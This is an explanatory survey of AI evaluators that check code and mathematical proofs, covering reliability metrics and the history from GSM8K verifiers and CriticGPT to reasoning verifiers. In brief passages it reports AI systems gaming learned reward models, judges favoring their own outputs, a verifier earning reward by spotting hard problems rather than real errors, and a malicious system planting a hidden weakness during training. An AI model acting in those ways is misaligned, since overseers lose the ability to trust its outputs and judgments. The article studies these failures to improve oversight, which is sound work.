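# AI systems that check code, proofs and research, and the forecasts of their arrival

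## What an AI evaluator is and how its reliability is measured

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges work by a person or another AI system. Software companies use evaluators to review code before it goes into a product, and mathematicians use them to look for gaps in proofs. Evaluators are in demand because generators, the AI systems that write the code and proofs, now produce more than qualified people can read.

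On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts covering 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the computing for each result cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a program can check, and someone has to read the rest.

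*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls the release industrial pollution. The two computer scientists argued with Alan Perlis in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticizing it and building on it, and they now expect the flood of manuscripts to exhaust the attention this takes. Their essay is a polemic, and it goes too far in treating the proofs as dead artifacts. But attention would be a problem even if every proof were right, because a correct proof takes about as long to read as a wrong one. An evaluator can take over some of the checking, but it does much less for the shared understanding that DeMillo and Lipton mainly care about.

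In software, work piles up between writing code and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub as they adopted successive AI tools. By the time developers were using autonomous agents, commits (saved changes to code) had risen by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. The economists attribute the gap to later human steps, including review.

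AI reviewers do not clearly help developers keep up with code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company, where the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Developers who used AI for reviewing reported no less trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. AI review may save little time, or the developers with the most code to review may have been the first to try it. We can't tell which from a single survey.

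### Verifiers, critics and reward models

Code review centers on the pull request, a proposed set of changes to a code base. The author submits the changes, reviewers read them and comment on particular lines, and the author revises. The reviewers then either reject the changes or accept them for merging into the shared code.

Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, which mix ordinary language with symbols and omit steps that a trained reader can supply. A formal proof spells out every step in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs mathematics benchmarks, describes checking informal proofs as extremely labor-intensive. When a Lean proof passes, the main remaining worry is whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

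Evaluators differ in their output. A verifier returns a verdict. For code, it might read a pull request and the requirement the change should meet, then answer yes or no. For mathematics, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a system that marks each proposed solution PASS or REJECT. A critic describes the faults it finds. It attaches comments to lines of code in a pull request, or it might point out that the fourth step of a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero. A reward model returns a score, which a developer uses to train another model. It might score many attempts at the same programming task or proof, and training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more common.

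One system can fill all of these roles, but serving as a reward model is the most demanding. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a verifier. Its acceptances must track the truth, it must take far fewer resources to run than generation does, and its verdicts must hold up against a generator trained to win its approval. Learned evaluators fail the last requirement. The paper cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a generator was trained against a fixed reward model. The generator's score kept rising while the real quality of its output peaked and then fell.

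Some work can be checked without an AI evaluator. A programmer can run a function for the greatest common divisor on 15 and 20 and see whether it returns 5. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, calls this functional correctness and recommends it wherever a task allows it. Evaluators are for finding errors that such tests miss. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write, and an informal proof has no tests to run.

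### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

Precision and recall measure a critic's reliability. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the critic reports. If a pull request contains eight faults and a critic reports ten, of which six are real, the critic's precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. Low precision wastes developers' time immediately because they have to read the false alarms, while the faults missed through low recall surface later, when the code is in use.

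Recall is harder to trust because computing it requires a complete list of the faults in the code, which nobody has for real software. Published figures therefore give only the share of listed faults that the critic found. If the critic finds a real fault that isn't on the list, the experimenter may count it as a false alarm.

A verifier's reliability is usually measured by its true negative rate (TNR), the share of invalid solutions it rejects, and its false negative rate (FNR), the share of valid solutions it rejects. A verifier that rejects 90 of 100 invalid proofs and 1 of 20 valid ones has a TNR of 90% and an FNR of 5%.

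The word "negative" in these names is a trap for anyone who reads about both fields. Work on code review usually counts a fault as the positive case, as a doctor counts a disease. Work on proof verification usually counts a valid solution as the positive case. The same event then gets opposite names:

| Event | Code review | Proof verification |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator catches faulty work | true positive | true negative |
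| Evaluator lets faulty work through | false negative | false positive |
| Evaluator faults sound work | false positive | false negative |
| Evaluator accepts sound work | true negative | true positive |

So a "low false negative rate" means few missed bugs in the literature on code and few correct proofs rejected in the literature on proofs. Some papers also depart from their field's convention. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert-checked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, treats correct solutions as the positive class throughout, including for code. Its "recall" is the share of correct solutions that a model accepts and does not measure how many faults the model catches.

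*FindTheFlaws* can also be used to test whether an evaluator reaches the right verdict for the right reason. Models had to classify each solution as correct or flawed and, if it was flawed, name the error that a human expert had named. One part of the programming data consists entirely of arguments that reach the correct verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. An evaluator that checks only verdicts would approve all of them, although such an argument may be worse than none for a developer who has to repair the program.

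### How much an expert still has to read

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure where valid work is rare, though it is the most natural one. If 1% of a generator's solutions to hard problems are valid, a verifier that rejects everything is right 99% of the time but finds none of the valid solutions. A verifier with a TNR of 90% and an FNR of 5% is right only about 90% of the time, but it accepts 95% of the valid solutions and rejects 90% of the invalid ones.

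Nie and colleagues, who built a proof verifier called OSVerify, propose a measure closer to what people want from such a tool: the number of candidates that an expert must read for each valid one that the verifier keeps. It takes a few lines to derive. Let *p* be the share of valid candidates among *N*. The verifier keeps *Np*(1 − FNR) valid candidates and lets through *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) invalid ones. The expert has to read both groups, since nothing marks which is which. Dividing the total by the number of valid candidates gives

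$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\mathrm{TNR})}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}$$

With the FNR held at 5%, the formula gives these reading loads:

| TNR | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.7 | 53 | 527 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 11 | 106 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 2 | 12 |

Without a verifier, an expert facing a 1% success rate reads 100 candidates for each valid one. A verifier with a true negative rate (TNR) of 50% only about halves that number. Raising the TNR from 90% to 99%, which might look like a small gain on a benchmark, cuts it from 11 to 2. The success rate matters as much as the TNR. A verifier that leaves two candidates to read for each valid one when one in ten is valid leaves 106 when one in a thousand is, so the same verifier could be excellent on coursework but close to useless on open problems.

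A higher FNR also increases the reading load. With a TNR of 90% and *p* at 1%, raising the FNR from 5% to 50% nearly doubles the load, from 11 to about 21. At an FNR of 50%, the evaluator also rejects half of the valid solutions, so no one will see them, and the formula does not count this loss. Nie and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on the FNR first, then look for the highest TNR under it.

A TNR means little without its FNR, because the two move together. Developers often run a verifier several times on the same solution and reject the solution if enough of the verdicts are negative. Rejecting after a single negative verdict catches more bad work but also throws away more good work, while requiring every verdict to be negative lowers both rates. A higher TNR may therefore only reflect a stricter threshold, unless the FNR has stayed the same.

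The formula also assumes that every candidate takes the same time to read, whereas an expert might dismiss a silly proof in a minute and spend a week on a subtle one. And although neither rate depends on *p*, both depend on the kind of work under review. A TNR measured on a benchmark full of clumsy errors will probably be too high for a stronger generator, whose remaining errors are harder to see.

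### Whether checking is easier than producing

The case for building evaluators relies on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing correct work and checking it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap to search, since a generator has to find a solution among a vast number of possibilities while a verifier looks at one candidate. Anyone with a verifier can also generate solutions, though slowly, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. The P versus NP question in theoretical computer science is essentially whether some method can always avoid that search. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points to a parallel in psychology, where people recognize a right answer more easily than they recall it.

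This reasoning applies best to exact checks. An AI verifier of informal proofs makes an approximate judgment, and finding one false step in forty pages is itself a search. Nie and colleagues therefore expect a second gap within verification, with suspected errors easier to confirm than to find.

Measurements partly support the claim that models verify work better than they generate it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking advanced mathematics step by step, had three models check their own solutions. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step without reading it would agree with the human annotators only on the steps it had written correctly, so the two shares would be equal. The models therefore did better than blanket approval, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the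 wrong steps they caught. *The Future of Facts* also cites one study that found no gap between verification and generation on a set of factual questions, and another that documents cases where models generate better than they verify.

A model that checks its own work may also show self-preference, a tendency to favor its own output. Huyen explains that whatever makes a model likely to write a response also leads it to rate that response highly. In a 2023 experiment that Huyen cites, GPT-4 favored its own answers with a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one. These were early chat models, so the figures cannot be assumed to apply to current code reviewers. A raw win rate also doesn't separate bias from quality, since a strong model's answers may deserve to win.

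Using a different model as the reviewer may not remove the problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes evaluators as favoring outputs that resemble their own, and models with similar training may well produce similar outputs. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said that their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

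### Four meanings of arrival

A forecast that AI evaluators will arrive by a certain year can refer to four different events, and they need not happen in order.

The least demanding claim of reliability is that an evaluator scores well on a test. A researcher can establish this in an afternoon, given a set of solutions with trustworthy labels, but the score predicts performance in practice only if the test resembles the work in difficulty and in the share of solutions that are valid.

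In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. Routine use doesn't by itself show that a tool is reliable, since authors lose little by trying one and may use it even if its recall is mediocre. People can also start using a tool before there are standards for its use. In the survey that Kerner reported, only 14% said that their organizations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

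It is harder to establish that an evaluator is as reliable as a competent expert, partly because experts also make mistakes and partly because good comparisons are expensive. Recchia and colleagues compared models with a human clinician on the medical questions. For two of their other datasets, the "expert baseline" was the agreement between o3, an OpenAI model, and the people who wrote the solutions about where the first error was. o3 was given both the correct and the flawed version. This baseline is a reasonable yardstick for locating errors, but it does not measure how well a human expert performs unaided, so a model that matches it has not necessarily matched an expert.

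The last meaning is that people accept an evaluator's decisions without checking them. Whether they do depends on policy as well as performance, and organizations already disagree about it. Newman and colleagues describe a software company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code, and a mid-sized firm where AI review largely replaced human review after management ordered a doubling of output. Neither case is evidence that the evaluators had first reached expert reliability. Guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, and OWASP, a software security foundation, require a human to review every pull request, both for security and so that a person is responsible for the change. Better evaluators could weaken the security argument, but they would not remove the need for a responsible person.

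## Before late 2024: from proof assistants to the first trained critics

Programs checked mathematics and code for decades before AI evaluators existed. They applied fixed rules, so people could trust their results, but they could settle only a narrow range of questions.

A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) accepts a formal proof only if its kernel, a small program at its core, confirms that every step follows the rules of logic. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used Coq to check the four color theorem, whose earlier proofs depended on computer calculations too long for anyone to verify by hand. But a kernel can't check an informal proof, or whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Proofs about software have the same limit. As LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) points out, somebody first has to specify what "correct" means, and for most business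 software that means interpreting ambiguous requests. Formal verification also takes specialists, so it stayed mostly in fields such as aerospace, cryptography and hardware design. Language models can now write many of the formal proofs, which the kernel still checks.

A static analyzer checks a program without running it, looking for patterns that usually signal a mistake, such as a variable used before it has a value. It has no information about the program's purpose, so it won't flag a payroll function for using the wrong tax rate. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem also rules out a perfect analyzer, because no procedure can answer a nontrivial question about behavior for every possible program, so real analyzers miss some faults or raise false alarms. Developers still use them, now alongside AI reviewers.

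Human readers can judge what code is for. In a formal inspection, colleagues read the code together by a set procedure, usually before testing it. According to LeadDev, the software analyst Capers Jones reported in 2008 that formal inspections found 60–65% of latent defects, against about 30% for most forms of testing. If an inspection catches 65% of the defects and one round of testing catches 30% of the rest, about a quarter survive, which is why careful teams combined several methods. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) reported that American projects removed an average of about 85% of defects before delivery, and held that no project could exceed 95% without inspections and static analysis before testing. All these figures measure recall, and they leave out defects that nobody ever found.

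Inspections took a lot of skilled time, and researchers disputed whether they were worth it. Companies such as Google and Microsoft adopted a lighter review, in which a colleague reads each change using software tools. Jones's 60–65% figure doesn't measure the recall of a developer skimming a pull request.

### Using AI to help people judge AI

In 2018 AI researchers took up the separate problem of how people could supervise AI systems whose work they could no longer judge unaided. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one. Later that year Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people train an AI assistant on tasks they can judge themselves, then use it to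 help judge harder tasks, which lets them train a better assistant. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. Nobody could find every bug in it, but if a second model names a line and an input that makes it fail, a person can confirm the bug fairly easily. Leike also concedes that after more rounds of this process it becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant. Trained critics such as CriticGPT later put the first round into practice.

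Recursive reward modeling needs evaluation to be easier than generation. By 2022 Leike was leading alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) at OpenAI, and Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) defends the principle with examples from many fields, including the P versus NP question and everyday judgments. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and companies judge an employee's work in far less time than the work took. Leike also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognizing that the encrypted file contains one.

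The step from these examples to research matters most, because Leike's plan was for AI systems to do alignment research while people judged the results. Leike supports that step with an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that sent some papers to two separate committees. Leike estimates that writing such a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12. The committees nevertheless agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight 94% of the time.

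The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 62% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). At the same acceptance rate, the 23% disagreement means that each committee would reject nearly half of what the other accepted. The reviewers evidently agreed much more about which papers were weak than about which of the better ones to accept.

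The main objection to Leike's argument is that spotting bad work is a different skill from ranking good work, and a research program needs both because it has to decide which results to build on. A reader may need only an hour or two to dismiss a sloppy paper, but finding out whether a respectable one is right or useful can take a field years. In psychology, many follow-up studies built on findings that later failed to replicate. So evaluation may be somewhat easier than generation, but not easy enough to make automated research safe to rely on. One reply is that AI systems could pursue many directions at once, so backing a mediocre idea would do little harm. That seems right for ordinary research, but much less so when a mistaken result would decide how somebody trains a dangerous system.

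Leike does not claim that the NeurIPS figures prove that alignment research is easier to judge than to produce. He also argues that if it weren't easier, a person who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. But this only shows that people need to be able to recognize a solution eventually, perhaps after years of argument.

The essay also names two cases where the principle might fail outright. One is work designed to deceive. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. The other is code too risky to run before review. Rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

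### Verifiers for school mathematics

A year before Leike's essay, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had tested whether a model could gain from checking its own candidates. The OpenAI team commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They kept about 1,000 for testing and trained models from the GPT-3 family on the rest, in three steps:

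1. They fine-tuned a generator, meaning that they continued its training on the new problems, for only two passes through the data. With longer training its solutions became too alike.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
3. They trained a verifier on these marked solutions to estimate the probability that a solution was correct.

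For each test problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to making the model about 30 times larger. The verifier did not help when the training set was small.

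It is less clear how much checking the verifier did. A large generator with a small verifier beat a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse cues. The training labels also marked solutions as correct when they reached the right number through faulty reasoning. Generating more candidates helped only up to about 400 per problem. Beyond that the results got worse, probably because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly. Picking the best of 100 solutions is also easier than judging whether each one is correct, because a verifier can give many wrong solutions high scores and still succeed if a right one scores highest.

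Cobbe and colleagues had also estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the test problems through fine-tuning alone. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported that a model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 81.5% with the help of a verifier. Before the verifier was added, training on problems and solutions written by the larger GPT-3.5 had already raised the small model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%.

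### Marking every step

Cobbe's verifier learned from final answers, a method called outcome supervision. Under process supervision, the verifier learns from a mark on each step. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics in 2022 and found similar final results. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with GPT-4, far more human labeling and harder, competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark.

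Paid labelers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. The training set had about 800,000 marked steps from 75,000 solutions. To avoid paying for uninformative labels, the team mostly showed labelers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, so the model must have misrated at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

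The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution, which puts long solutions at a slight disadvantage. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%, and a single step at 10% limits the score to at most 10%. For each of 500 held-out problems, the reward model chose among 1,860 solutions, and its choice had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. It beat the model trained on outcomes and a majority vote among the solutions, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

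Since problems from MATH circulate online, GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. Lightman and colleagues therefore also tried 234 questions from exams newer than the training data, with 100 candidates each:

| Exam | Final-answer training | Step training | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
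| AMC 10/12 (competitions) | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

Training on final answers did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams, so a trained verifier was no guarantee of improvement.

The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of the labels. The team therefore trained small models on identical solutions and varied only the labels, using the large step-trained model in place of human labelers. Models trained on step labels did better at every size of training set. The gap was small with little data, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues had not seen one. Step labels probably helped because they show where a solution went wrong, while a final answer shows only that it did.

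The step-trained model could still accept wrong solutions. In one problem, two people exchange balls from bags that hold one ball of each of five colors. A solution counted only half the ways to swap balls of the same color, but the mistake sounded plausible and the model accepted it. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the 78.2% can include solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. This score would be of little use for proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

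Human step labels were too expensive to remain the main source of training data. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) traces the move to automatic labels and then to labels from formal verification tools. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes back to rewarding only the final verdict. Its verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and rewarding correct verdicts also improves its judgments of individual steps.

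### General models as judges

Open-ended chatbot replies, unlike mathematics problems, have no right answer to check against, so developers relied on human ratings until they began asking a strong general model which of two replies was better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this practice. Six models answered 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to coding, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing the answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

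This result made model judges popular, but it showed only that they matched human preferences, and a majority of people can prefer a wrong answer. Agreement was close to 100% when one of the two competing models was much better and about 70% when they were evenly matched, as we would expect if the objection to Leike is right.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for particular biases:

- **Position.** They asked each judge to compare two similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. As a remedy, they asked twice and counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders.
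- **Length.** They took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, GPT-4 only 8.7%.
- **Self-preference.** The higher win rates that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave their own answers, which Huyen cites, come from this study. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish a bias. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself at all.

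Errors in grading mathematics were more worrying. In 20 judgments on ten questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, sometimes on a problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, though it often copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. When it solved the problem without seeing those answers and then received its own solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. The sample is tiny, but the effect is large, and it shows that a model can be able to solve a problem and still misgrade answers to it.

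Researchers soon trained models specifically for judging, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus among them. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers, where random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o, prompted to write its own answer before comparing the pair, scored between 51% and 75% depending on the category.

### Code reviewers that imitated comments

Anshul Gupta and Neel Sundaresan had applied deep learning to code review by 2018. The learned code reviewers that followed in 2021 and 2022 came from software engineering research and drew little on the experiments with verifiers and judges. Their developers trained comparatively small language models on past code changes paired with the comments human reviewers had left. CodeReviewer, for example, could predict whether a change needed a comment, write the comment and revise the code. AUGER specialized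 in writing comments.

Researchers commonly scored such comments with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short runs of words a text shares with a human reference. Suppose the human reviewer wrote "This will crash if the list is empty." A model that writes "Handle the zero-length case before indexing" has found the same bug, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference. A model that writes "This will crash if the list is sorted" matches seven words out of eight and is wrong. A model also scores poorly if it finds a real fault that the human reviewer didn't mention. A low score therefore didn't necessarily mean that a review was bad, and stock phrases could raise a score.

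Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, examined 104 papers and found that poorly matched measures remained in use after these early models had been replaced. They recommend running the code where possible and comparing a review with several acceptable ones. SWR-Bench, a newer benchmark they describe, uses 1,000 manually verified pull requests and checks whether a review covers the known issues, regardless of wording. As general language models replaced specialized models for writing review comments, research shifted toward testing the reviewing step itself. Only 14 of the 60 earlier datasets in the survey tested this step, compared with 22 of the 31 later ones.

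### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

Scoring a critic by the faults it finds requires work with known faults. In his talk, Leike credits William Saunders with a simple method, which is to damage a real answer on purpose and test whether reviewers find the damage more often with AI help than without it. Saunders and colleagues used damaged summaries in this way in 2022. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) introduced the models they had trained to describe flaws in summaries, and Leike's essay reports that people found 50% more flaws with this help. The result showed that critiques could help, but the task was easy enough for people to do alone, so it did not show that critiques would help with tasks people find hard.

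OpenAI's superalignment team, formed in 2023 to find ways to supervise much more capable AI, then applied the idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. It reads a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes suspicious passages and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT wrote code to keep users inside a safe folder by checking the start of a file's path. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around the check with a folder whose name began the same way.

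Most of the training data came from planted bugs. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review. Contractors had access to an existing critic and were supposed to use only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The team did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside the description of the bug. Someone who has just planted a bug can easily tell which critique found it, while a rater who doesn't know the code may be swayed by style or by an obscure claim that is hard to check. In automated tests, critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

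The rest of the training used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for chatbots. The team trained a reward model to predict the contractors' rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that scored well. When the critic was in use, a search generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest total of reward score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus gave longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms, so the team could trade precision against recall without retraining the critic.

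For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote their own reviews. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough, and then because the bugs were difficult. They expect that some people could beat the models, so the study compares CriticGPT with typical paid reviewers and gives little evidence about the best programmers.

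Planted bugs also favor a critic trained on them. The evidence is weaker for bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and a contractor had already caught. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same figure for a different comparison, the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT. Without the search step, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on these bugs, because training had made it more cautious.

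Human reviews contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete, wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone and raised fewer false alarms than the model alone. Raters preferred these reviews to those of unassisted contractors more than 60% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its critique may have influenced the second rater. Even so, the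 result suggests that human raters were missing a fair number of errors in ChatGPT's training data.

CriticGPT read one short piece of code at a time. It couldn't open other files or run anything, and the team had not studied bugs spread across many parts of a program. The code reviewer that OpenAI later trained as part of GPT-5-Codex can search a whole repository and run code.

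## Late 2024 to 2025: evaluators that reason before they judge

Access to a repository and tools helps a code reviewer, but in mathematics there is often nothing to run, so researchers worked on how an evaluator reaches its verdict. From the second half of 2024, evaluators increasingly wrote out an analysis before giving a score and used more inference compute, the computing that goes into a single request. Many learned to judge through reinforcement learning, the reward-driven training OpenAI had used for CriticGPT. Their training labels came mostly from other models or automatic checks, whereas Lightman and colleagues had relied on paid labelers.

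### A written analysis in place of a bare score

The verifiers of 2021 to 2023 read a solution and returned a number without working anything out first. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a generative reward model, which produces text. Given a problem and a solution, it checks the solution step by step in writing, then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". When the team left out the written check and asked only the question, the model did only about as well as conventional verifiers or slightly better, so most of the improvement over them came from the written check.

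In one test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month and to Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution being checked took $10 as the full price of both discounted services, so it priced the pair at $8 instead of $16 and concluded that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. A conventional verifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the pair, found the mismatch and gave the solution a probability of 0.0015.

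On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems from Cobbe's study, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% unaided and 93.4% when a generative verifier chose among its solutions. The gain over a conventional verifier was smaller. When both types were trained only on school problems, the generative verifier reached 56.1% on college mathematics and 53.5% on abstract algebra, compared with 53.0% and 50.0% for the conventional one.

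Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the analyses used for training. A model that guesses yes or no is right half the time, so keeping every analysis with a correct verdict would have kept many bad ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed Gemini a solution with the right answer while it wrote, the same kind of help that had cut GPT-4's grading failures in the study by Zheng and colleagues. They left this reference out when training the verifier, so it had to learn to find faults without one. The verifier, built on a weaker model from Google's Gemma family, did better than Gemini did when simply asked to judge.

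### More computing for each judgment

Running a conventional verifier again adds nothing, because it returns the same number every time. A written analysis can differ from run to run, and averaging several runs (Zhang and colleagues used 32) cancels some of the mistakes.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to general questions, many of which have no single right answer. Their evaluator, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters. For each question, it writes its own criteria, critiques the responses against them and scores each response from 1 to 10. Its criteria tend to vary between runs, and the system adds up the scores from all the runs. Across several benchmarks that test whether an evaluator can pick the best response, its average was 67.9% with one run, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. The team also trained a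 second model to predict which critiques were sound. When this model discarded half of the 32 runs, the average rose to 72.8%.

These gains are modest for 32 times the computing. If a judge picked the better of two answers 68% of the time and its errors were independent from run to run, a majority of 31 runs would be right about 98% of the time. The actual gain was about three points, so the runs mostly made the same mistakes, and voting can't remove a mistake that every run makes. Still, repeating judgments can be a cheaper way to improve accuracy than using a larger model. On one benchmark, 32 votes from DeepSeek-GRM did about as well as a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model on a sample of 300 questions, so long reasoning alone doesn't make a good general judge.

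### Reinforcement learning on the judgment itself

DeepSeek-GRM had learned partly through reinforcement learning. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) of ByteDance measured more directly how much such training can add. They started with a model that already reasoned at length and trained it to judge solutions. The model read a problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with 1 for a correct solution or 0 for an incorrect one. It earned a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't. A program had produced the labels by comparing each solution's final answer with the known answer.

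Shi and Jin dropped training problems whose 16 sample solutions were all correct or all wrong. If all 16 were wrong, for example, the model could earn its reward by detecting that the problem was hard, without finding any mistake.

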